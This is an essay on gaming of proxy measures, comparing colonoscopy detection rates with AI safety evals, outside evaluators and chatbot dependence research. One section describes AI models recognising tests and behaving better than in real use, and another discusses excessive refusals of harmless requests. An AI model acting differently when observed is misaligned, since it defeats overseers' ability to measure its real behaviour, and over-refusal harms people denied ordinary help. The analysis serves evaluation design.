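The headline score improves from 95% to 99%. The new version gives four fewer harmful answers but turns away 9,990 more people with ordinary questions, about 2,500 for each harmful answer prevented. That could be worth it if the answers would help someone make a weapon, but clearly not if they were rude jokes. A developer who publishes only the refusal rate hides this trade-off. Some of the people turned away may also have needed help, for example with a question about an overdose, so excessive refusals can cause the kind of harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

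### Better behaviour under observation

In the covert filming study mentioned earlier, *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording* (2012), researchers put video recorders in every examination room at one institution and asked the nurses and technicians not to discuss them with the doctors. They filmed 8 to 10 colonoscopies by each of seven doctors, then announced that they would be filming for quality review, without mentioning the earlier recordings, and filmed 8 to 10 more.

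An expert graded 98 of the recordings without knowing which were which. Average quality rose from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5 after the announcement. The time spent searching, excluding cleaning and removing growths, rose from 4.9 to 7.3 minutes. Scores improved for all seven doctors, and the two quickest slowed down the most. So the doctors already knew how to examine a bowel properly but had not been doing it.

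Unlike that study, *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (2016) measured adenoma detection. At a Swiss university hospital, researchers timed seven experienced doctors, first secretly and then openly. *Measuring the observer (Hawthorne) effect on adenoma detection rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) compared colonoscopies in Montreal that a research assistant watched and filmed with earlier ones by the same four doctors.

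| | Unaware or unobserved | Aware or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss hospital, examinations | 355 | 203 |
| Swiss hospital, ADR | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| Montreal, examinations | 360 | 327 |
| Montreal, ADR | 28.3% | 39.4% |

These gains are bigger than detection software usually brings, but neither study assigned examinations at random. In both, the unobserved examinations came first, so other changes over time could have contributed. In Montreal the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four doctors, who performed just over half of the observed examinations. In the Swiss study the adjusted odds ratio is 4.4, but the raw percentages give about 2.1, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Monitoring another small group of doctors made no significant difference.

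Extra care under observation is not gaming if the observation never stops, because patients get a better examination. It becomes a problem when a clinic measures occasionally and treats the result as typical. If the Swiss doctors had been observed for one month a year, their measured ADR would have been 36%, while their average over the whole year would have been under 23%. Rex notes that continuous recording of every examination is now available but not widely used. It is unclear whether doctors would stay careful once they realised that nobody had time to watch all the recordings.

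### When the AI system recognises the test

For AI, the system under examination may notice the examiner. Recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model, report that models often recognise tests or suspect that they are in one. Recognition alone does not distort a score, since a model may behave the same way regardless. If its behaviour does change, the score becomes a mixture:

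measured rate = r × rate when the model recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it does not

where r is the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases when it takes the situation to be real and in 0.5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.2%, less than a third of the rate in real use. Now suppose the next version behaves in exactly the same way but recognises 95% of tests. The measured rate falls to about 0.7%, and the developer appears to have cut misbehaviour by more than 40%.

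The test can also overstate the danger, because a model that concludes nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. A developer can't correct the score without knowing how recognizing a test affects that particular model.

One partial check is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and scenarios that look artificial may also be the most extreme, in which case behaviour would differ anyway. It is better to compare versions of the same scenario that differ only in how realistic they look.

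A test that the model cannot tell from ordinary use works like a hidden camera. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations, described earlier, comes close to this, but it works less well for rare and dangerous situations. Measuring behaviour in real traffic after release, with the same grader that scored the tests, works like continuous recording. A model that does well on tests but behaves worse in use should then lose its good score, though only after users have encountered the behaviour.

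### Signs that somebody is gaming the measure

An organisation that has closed the known routes should still look for traces of others.

**Scores may bunch just above a threshold.** In a large group of doctors, we would expect about as many to score slightly below 35% as slightly above it. Suppose 40 doctors score within two points of 35%, 12 below and 28 above. If both sides were equally likely, 28 or more would score above it less than one time in a hundred. Gaming could produce this split, but so could honest effort, because a doctor at 34% has good reason to be more careful. For AI, the check needs scores from many comparable models, which are seldom available.

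**Reported values may differ from audited ones.** An auditor could take 200 of a doctor's examinations and use the patients' notes to label the reason for each, without knowing what the doctor found. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. If the auditor disagrees with 24 of the doctor's labels and 12 of those errors raised the doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR), the doctor is probably just careless, but carelessness is a very unlikely explanation if 22 of them raised it. An outside group can rerun a sample of a developer's published evals and check whether the discrepancies mostly favor the developer.

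The Montreal study contains a possible example. Unobserved doctors reported a median withdrawal time of 8.0 minutes, while the research assistant timed the observed examinations with a stopwatch at 6.9 minutes. Doctors would probably take longer when someone is timing them, so the self-reported times may have been too high. However, the two groups of examinations involved different patients, and a regression analysis found no clear difference in average times.

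**Related measures may move apart.** Each kind of gaming raises one number and leaves a neighbouring one behind.

| Kind of gaming | What rises | What fails to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling patients | Screening ADR | ADR for all examinations |
| Stopping after one adenoma | ADR | Further adenomas per patient |
| Removing harmless polyps | Polyp detection rate | ADR |
| Pressing on despite pain | Share of complete examinations | Comfort, as rated by a nurse |
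| Training on the test | Score on published questions | Score on new questions |
| Fixing only the tested failure | Score on the original cases | Score on new cases of the same kind |
| Refusing too much | Refusals of harmful requests | Answers to harmless requests |

A gap of this kind can arise without gaming, and small samples can exaggerate it. In Montreal, observed doctors' adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 39% higher in relative terms, but their detection of advanced adenomas was only 16% higher, at 5.8% of patients compared with 5.0%. With so few patients, chance could easily account for this difference, rather than a drift towards detecting trivial growths. If advanced detection had also risen by 39%, it would have reached about 7%.

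The same study shows how differences in record-keeping can look like padding. The laboratory found only normal tissue in 8.0% of the growths from observed examinations and 0.3% of those from unobserved ones, which could suggest that doctors removed growths less selectively when observed. But the unobserved group had more results under "other" (16.6% compared with 3.3%), so staff may have filed the same findings differently. The ratio of ADR to polyp detection rate, which padding would lower, rose from 53% to 63%.

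Any of these signs is therefore a reason to audit, but not yet to accuse. How the organisation responds also affects whether people start gaming. Catlow and colleagues found that unmet targets made participants anxious and led them to question the motives behind the feedback and consider gaming. Criticism without a plan for improvement also risked damaging the confidence they needed to do the procedure well. Others who were below an aspirational target were falsely reassured by comparing themselves with colleagues. The researchers recommend making clear that feedback is meant to support improvement, providing plans aimed at specific behaviours, and offering in-person help to those who have lost confidence.

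## Set thresholds, decide provisionally and audit

Even a well-protected measure gives only a probability that harm will follow, and somebody has to act on it years before the outcome is known. How sure they need to be depends on the action, which is worth taking when

probability of harm > cost of the action / harm the action would prevent

Suppose a chatbot feature might weaken students' skills, which would do $20 million of damage. Warning heavy users costs $100,000 and would prevent a quarter of the damage, so it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2%. Switching the feature off would cost $3 million more and prevent the other $15 million, so it is worthwhile above 20%. A developer who thinks the probability is 10% should therefore send the warning and leave the feature on, an option that a single pass mark would not allow.

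### How the minimum detection rate rose

US specialists have had a pass mark for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) since 2002, and have raised it twice.

| Year | Overall | Men | Women | Examinations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20% | 25% | 15% | Limited to first-time screening from 2006 |
| 2015 | 25% | 30% | 20% | First-time screening |
| 2024 | 35% | 40% | 30% | Screening, follow-up and symptoms, from age 45 |

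The 2002 target was based on average rates in screening studies, because there were no cancer data yet. By 2015, the Polish and Californian registry studies had linked higher rates to fewer cancers, which gave the specialist societies grounds to raise the target. By 2024, a larger American study had found the lowest risk among patients whose doctors had rates of 35% to 39.9%. According to MDedge's *Five Key Measures to Ensure a Quality Colonoscopy*, the task force now recommends that doctors with rates below 35% "undertake remedial measures".

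The last rise of ten points tightened the standard by less than ten points, because the new rule also counts more kinds of examination. Counting them raised the median ADR by 6.6 points in the study of 487 doctors described earlier, but partly because the study included some patients whom the US rule excludes. The standard therefore tightened by at least a third of the ten points, and perhaps by much more.

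All three figures are minimums, meaning that somebody has to step in if performance falls below them. An aspiration is a level that good performers can aim for without being penalised for missing it. If an organisation uses one number for both, the number will either be so high that many competent people fail it or so low that most of them already meet it.

### What a pass mark does to effort

By the 3% rule, a doctor who improves from 20% to 21% prevents about 50% more cancers than one who improves from 34% to 35% with the same number of patients, because the first doctor's patients have more cancers left to prevent. But only the second doctor reaches the 35% threshold. The first may decide that 35% is out of reach, and a doctor already at 45% gains nothing under the threshold by improving. Similarly, if a model must refuse 99% of dangerous requests, that threshold gives its developer no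 reason to go from 99.1% to 99.9%, although doing so would cut dangerous answers by almost 90%.

Chance is most likely to misclassify doctors whose true rate is near the 35% threshold. With 400 examinations, a doctor whose true adenoma detection rate is 37% has about a one in five chance of scoring below 35%, and a doctor at 33% has about the same chance of passing. A clinic could instead intervene immediately with doctors who score below 30%, leave those above 40% alone, and gather more evidence on the rest by reviewing recordings or waiting for another year's figures. Doctors would still get their own results every year, which would give those far from the threshold some reason to improve.

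Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2026, when its public risk report estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as "about 2, and possibly more" instead of only placing the best estimate below 2.

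### Monthly emails to English doctors

The English researchers who interviewed doctors about gaming later tested feedback without financial incentives. In *Nationally Automated Colonoscopy Performance Feedback Increases Polyp Detection* (2024), Catlow, Sharp and colleagues randomly assigned 36 National Health Service centres, where 541 participants performed colonoscopies, to receive feedback (19 centres) or continue as usual (17 centres). Participants at the feedback centres received a report by email every month for nine months, and the clinic's lead received a summary.

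Each report gave the person's average number of polyps found per 100 examinations, counting at most five per patient and adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. The researchers could not use the ADR because the national database does not collect pathology results. A colour-coded chart compared this average with a minimum of 58, which a quarter of participants had missed before the trial, and an aspirational target of 136, which a quarter had reached. An action plan then suggested changes in technique.

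| Difference between centres with and without emails (95% confidence interval) | During the nine months | In the three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted number of polyps | +7% (−1% to 14%) | +9% (−6% to 23%) |
| Unadjusted number of polyps | +10% (1% to 20%) | +8% (−10% to 26%) |
| Polyp detection rate | +10% (4% to 16%) | +7% (−5% to 20%) |

The main outcome, the adjusted number, narrowly missed statistical significance. After the emails stopped, the estimates barely fell, but the intervals widened because the later period had 15,960 examinations instead of 54,770. The trial therefore can't show whether the effect faded or persisted, although Catlow and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not last.

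Participants mostly made the easy changes. Those who received emails prescribed a drug that relaxes the bowel in 38.9% of examinations, compared with 27.6% at the other centres, though there is little evidence that the drug improves detection. They did not spend longer withdrawing the instrument, though there is much better evidence that this does. Slower examinations require finding time in a full day's schedule, whereas a prescription takes seconds to write.

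Gaming seems to have been rare. Of the 93 people in the email group who answered a questionnaire, two described a gaming strategy, although two-thirds of the group did not reply. The researchers also found no sign that participants were removing more harmless polyps from the lower bowel. The larger weakness is that the emails largely missed the doctors with most to gain. Those who agreed to join had been finding 103 polyps per 100 examinations, compared with 79.5 for colleagues who did not.

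### Why Medicare dropped the measure

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, adjusts doctors' pay through its Merit-based Incentive Payment System. It removed the screening ADR from that system for 2020. MDedge's *Adenoma detection rate removed from 2020 MIPS, or was it?* gives Medicare's four reasons and the specialist societies' replies.

Two of the agency's reasons were about patients. It argued that diet, income and other local factors affect how many people have adenomas, and that doctors who miss growths could still score well if adenomas are common among their patients. The societies answered that studies had found no effect from patients' income or sex mix. That is hard to reconcile with the societies' own separate targets for men and women. A doctor who finds adenomas in 40% of men and 30% of women scores 37% if seven in ten patients are men,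 which is above today's minimum, but 33% if three in ten are, which is below it. The societies offered to help develop rates standardised for age and sex, which would solve this part of the problem.

The agency's third reason was that the ADR is an "incidence measure", reflecting which patients have adenomas rather than how well the doctor looks for them. The societies were clearly right on this point, as the back-to-back examinations and the registry studies had already shown.

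The last reason was that the scoring system treats 100% as perfect, which no doctor can reach because some patients have no adenomas to find. The societies also protested that officials had treated 25%, a minimum, as a benchmark. The fault lay more in the payment formula than in the measure. The agency had already adjusted the formula for blood pressure and diabetes, giving top marks at 90%, and it could have set an attainable top mark for the ADR too. An older Medicare programme had avoided the scoring problem by paying doctors for reporting their ADR, whatever it was.

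The ADR remained in use outside the payment system, and the societies raised its minimum four years later. The agency's decision shows that a measure good enough to prompt doctors to look harder may need adjustment before payment depends on it. The decision is not evidence that payment corrupts the measure, because the agency did not cite gaming by doctors among its reasons.

### When a reward takes effort from other work

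The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why strong rewards can backfire even if nobody cheats. In their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. If the two compete for the same time, a bonus for the first reduces effort on the second. In simplified form, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

bonus = (value of measured work − k × value of unmeasured work) / (1 + cost of risk)

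where k is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The cost of risk grows with the noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of uncertain pay.

Suppose an extra minute spent searching for adenomas is worth $10 in prevented harm, and an extra minute spent removing them completely is worth $15. If each minute of searching takes 0.8 minutes from removal, the formula's numerator is 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −2, and any bonus for searching does harm. If each minute of searching takes 0.4 minutes from removal, the numerator is 4. With a cost of risk of 1, the best bonus is then $2 a minute, a fifth of what the searching is worth.

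An employer rarely knows k, because estimating it would require observing the work it cannot measure. It therefore has a reason to keep rewards weak until somebody measures the neglected task too. Some tasks help each other, so k is negative and a stronger reward makes sense. For example, a doctor who slows down to search for growths may also remove them more carefully.

For an AI developer, permission to release a model is worth far more than any doctor's bonus. If permission depends on evals for five harms, engineers will work on those harms, and slow-developing harms that nobody tests for will get less attention than they would have without the rule. A regulator could reduce this pressure by keeping some tests secret, or by requiring a minimum amount of work on harms that have no accepted test.

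### Approve first and confirm later

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a proxy, called a surrogate, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. A 2022 law also lets the agency require that the trial be under way before approval.

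Dean and colleagues note that many of these approvals never become full ones. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years.

| Result | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
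| Trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. More drug uses gained full approval than had been shown to help patients live longer or better, because the agency often accepted another proxy as confirmation. In the wider sample, 21 of the 48 conversions to full approval relied on how long patients went before their cancer grew. A drug whose benefit was not confirmed may still work, since a trial can be too small or too slow to show it. But patients took all of these drugs in the meantime, and for the most recent approvals in the study, withdrawal took about 3.6 years.

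Releasing an AI system on the same terms would require more of developers than the reporting laws do now:

1. Before release, the developer names the proxy, the harm it stands for and the result that would count against it.
2. A follow-up study with a comparison group has already begun to recruit.
3. The developer pays for the study in advance and keeps the usage records and a copy of the model until it ends, even if the product is retired.
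4. Permission lapses on a fixed date unless the study has reported on the harm itself and not on a second proxy.
5. Until then, the regulator can limit who may use the system, for example by age.

The obvious objection is that the model may be replaced before the study ends. If a developer releases a model in January 2027 and replaces it after 14 months, and the harm takes two years to appear, researchers will have to wait until March 2030 for results from the last users. By then the second successor will be in service, so withdrawing the first model would achieve nothing.

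The permission should therefore cover the measure as well as the model. If students who used the 2027 model lost skills even though it scored well on the eval, the regulator would stop accepting that eval for the model's successors, and the developer would need stronger evidence to keep them on the market. This gives the developer a reason to finish studying a model it no longer sells. It works only if the old and new models are similar enough for the result to apply to both, and somebody would have to check that.

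Published weights are harder to handle because nobody can recall the copies. A developer could first offer the model only through its own service, then publish the weights once the follow-up is complete. That would delay independent research and the many harmless uses of open models, possibly by years, so it is reasonable to require only when the suspected harm is grave. For a lesser harm, the regulator would have to treat publication as a final decision and ask for better evidence beforehand.

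### Audit some of the releases that pass

Once a score decides which releases skip further testing, a weakening link between score and harm can go unnoticed, as in the customer support example. Audit experiments can reveal it, if there are enough of them. If a share p of the releases that pass are harmful, and auditors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harmful share of passed releases | Audits | Chance of finding at least one |
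|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 88% |
| 2% | 20 | 33% |
| 2% | 149 | 95% |

Twenty audits are therefore enough to expose a bad measure, but too few to certify that a measure is good, because even if all 20 find no harm, the 3/N rule excludes only harmful shares above about 15%. The table's figures also hold only if audits detect every harmful release they examine. If they detect half, the 88% chance of finding at least one falls to 64%.

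No developer releases 149 major models, but many make hundreds of smaller changes to prompts, features and safeguards, and auditors can sample those. Fewer audits are also needed when the pool is small. If only 30 releases have passed and three are harmful, auditing 20 at random has a 97% chance of including at least one harmful release.

Auditors can concentrate on doubtful cases if they correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the rate of harm. Suppose 200 changes pass, 40 of them narrowly. The auditors examine 20 of the 40 and find four harmful, which implies about eight in that group. They examine 16 of the other 160 and find one harmful, which implies about ten. The estimate is therefore 18 out of 200, or 9%. Dividing the five harmful changes by the 36 audits would give 14%, which is too high because the auditors examined a larger share of the narrow passes, where harm was more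 likely.

An audit for a harm that takes two years to appear takes at least two years. Each release has to be randomly selected for audit, or not, when it launches, while researchers can still recruit users and randomly keep some of them on the old version for comparison. Someone outside the company should make the selection after the developer has committed to the release, so that the developer cannot prepare the selected releases more carefully.

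### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders check their safety work from inside. On October 15, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same in September. On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

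The terms differ between assessors, even at the same company. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
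|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evals and past transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Material in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
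| What the assessor can reveal about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

At OpenAI, METR will choose its own priorities, but within a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the company's managers will see material that the public cannot.

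Critics focused on whom the assessors may talk to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem able to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

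Anthropic gave METR broader access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The access was still useful because without it, nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the public claim about a factor of 2 with the more doubtful private one.

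Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they evaluate are a further weakness. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). With that much at stake, Accenture has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding a better system. By December 15, 2026, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support evaluators.

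Better access cannot make up for a poor measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Apollo Research (2026), however, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outsiders who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise during training and internal use. Assessors with good access could help develop the missing measures, but they should not yet certify a model as safe.

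These arrangements do not measure whether people are harmed years later. The OpenAI pilots last weeks or months and cover how models behave and whether safeguards catch bad behavior. An assessor of delayed harms would need usage records linked to health or school data, and a contract that ran for several years after the model was retired.

### When to suspend or retire a measure

An organisation should write down in advance what would make it stop trusting a measure, because by the time doubts appear, staff will have built targets, bonuses or release schedules around it. Suspending a measure means no longer basing decisions on it but still recording it, and retiring it means replacing it permanently. The numbers below are examples, and each organisation would have to set its own.

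| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Four or more of 20 audited passes prove harmful, where the accepted share was 5% | Suspend the measure and review everything it passed in the past year |
| The confirming study misses its deadline | Suspend until it reports |
| The study finds no link to the harm, with enough cases to have detected half the expected one | Retire |
| New technology changes how people or systems produce the score, and nobody completes a quick comparison within three months | Suspend for whoever uses the new technology |
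| An outside check finds that errors mostly favour the operator | Suspend for that operator and use the outside figures |
| Nearly everyone passes, but higher scores still go with less harm | Keep the measure and raise the minimum |
| Another measure predicts the harm better in two separate populations | Retire after recording both for a year |

The first condition balances false alarms against missed problems. If 5% of passed releases are harmful, 20 audits will find four or more less than 2% of the time, so a false alarm is unlikely. If 20% are harmful, one round of 20 audits will find at least four 59% of the time. Where a single failure could kill many people, one harmful release should be enough to suspend the measure.

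The decision should be made by someone whose release or bonus does not depend on the result. The document also needs to name a substitute measure, or managers will keep a discredited one because they have nothing else to use. For example, if a clinic suspended the adenoma detection rate (ADR) for doctors who use detection software, it could judge them on the randomly chosen examinations they perform without the software.

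## A worked plan for one harm: emotional dependence on chatbots

Researchers have tried several early measures of emotional dependence on chatbots, but nobody knows which of them predict lasting damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this dependence as intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. The plan below starts from the evidence so far, and its numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

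### What short trials have found

The best-known trial is a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

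The first version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. But whether people were assigned text or voice affected how long they used it (4.4 minutes a day for text, 6.2 for the engaging voice), so the adjustment could have created false differences. The revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but the study did not assign usage time, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

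The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all made a difference. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined finished the trial (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make its manner more or less "relationship-seeking", for example by having it claim feelings or show a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The more relationship-seeking versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the less relationship-seeking ones. But they had no detectable effect on emotional health,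 and the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) excludes all but tiny effects within that month. Either the damage takes longer to appear or this kind of sadness is a poor predictor of it.

Other experiments found different effects on loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults in which chatbot conversations seemed to leave people lonelier. Any relief may also be brief. *Beyond Her* (2026) found that the benefits for mildly distressed users of role-play companions were mostly limited to the same day and were followed by worse mood.

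The strongest evidence that chatbots affect people's social lives comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely, spent more time with other people, and was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI. Some asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Most (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, so the result applies more to ordinary use than to emotional dependence.

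### What developers see in conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimates that an update reduced responses that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. That figure measures the model's responses, so the number of dependent users may not have changed.

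An average across users can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations, then looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers graded attachment and dependency as none, mild, moderate or severe. Attachment is severe when the user's identity has become bound up with the AI, and dependency is severe when the user cannot function without it. Each severe form appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers treat both attachment and dependency as conditions that make harm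 more likely, not as harms in themselves.

They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude might distort their beliefs, values or decisions. This fits OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a bad proxy here.

### What happened after a year

Three studies have followed people for about twelve months, and none measured a clinical outcome. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries and surveyed them four times, the latter according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to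 use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again a year later. Heavier use at the start was not directly associated with later well-being. It did predict heavier use a year later, which was associated with slightly lower well-being. However, the researchers measured later use and later well-being at the same time, so they cannot tell which came first.

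The third study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), followed up an experiment in which some people held emotional conversations with an AI for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while others used AI as usual. It surveyed 114 of the 149 participants a year later and found no detectable lasting difference between these groups. Only seven of the 114 (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of a scale of problematic use.

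This evidence does not show that chatbots cause lasting dependence in typical users. It also cannot rule out serious harm to a small group, because the trials were short and the long studies were small or lost many of their heaviest users.

### Define the outcome

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The plan therefore counts affection for a chatbot as harm only when it damages the person's life.

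A case is an adult who, 24 months after joining the study, has been unable to cut down on chatbot use for at least three months despite trying, and has neglected work, study or close relationships because of that use. A trained interviewer decides whether someone meets this definition without knowing their earlier scores or hours of use. The study excludes people who meet the definition at the start. It attributes cases to chatbots as a class and keeps the monthly exposure records described earlier.

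Researchers should count serious social isolation as a separate outcome. Isolation has many causes other than chatbots, and combining it with dependence would make the results hard to interpret.

### Hours, flagged conversations or a questionnaire

Hours of use are the easiest proxy to obtain because a developer already has the data. But lonely people may use chatbots more because they are lonely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely at the start, and half of them become heavy users, compared with 10% of the other 800. Suppose also that 10% of the lonely users and 2% of the others later become seriously isolated, regardless of how much they use a chatbot.

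| | Lonely at the start | Not lonely | Later isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 heavy users | 100 | 80 | 11.6 (6.4%) |
| 820 light users | 100 | 720 | 24.4 (3.0%) |

Heavy users end up isolated more than twice as often as other users, even though chatbots caused none of the isolation. Measuring hours also treats a programmer's working day the same as a night spent confiding in a chatbot. In Suh and colleagues' study, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties explained about three times as much of the link between people's motives and later problematic use as frequency of use did. That comparison probably overstates the role of emotional use, because the scale for problematic use also includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety.

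The share of conversations flagged by a classifier is closer to the harm, but it can mislead. Long conversations give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of messages, and one flagged message is enough to flag the conversation, it will wrongly flag 5% of 10-message conversations and 63% of 200-message ones. Some classifiers also react to the chatbot's words, so a developer could lower the flagged share by stopping the chatbot from using pet names, even if users remained just as dependent.

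Comparisons between products can mislead too. Phang and colleagues found that voice conversations on the live service triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. In the trial, where people were randomly assigned to voice or text, text triggered them more often. The difference on the live service may therefore reflect who chooses voice and what they use it for.

Checks against human graders can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. The scale has four levels, so a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". A classifier can also miss most cases. If 4% of users eventually became dependent, a classifier that flagged 0.15% of users could identify at most about one in 27 of them.

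A short questionnaire can cover every chatbot a person uses, as well as their life outside the conversation. But people may not recognise or admit a problem, and those who have one may stop answering. Scores can also change without any change in health, as the sadness scores did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

Even so, the questionnaire is the best of the three by the criteria used earlier for choosing a measure. An independent body would send it every three months, so that the developer could not choose who received it. It would have five statements, rated from 1 to 5:

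- I use chatbots for longer than I mean to.
- I feel upset when I cannot use one.
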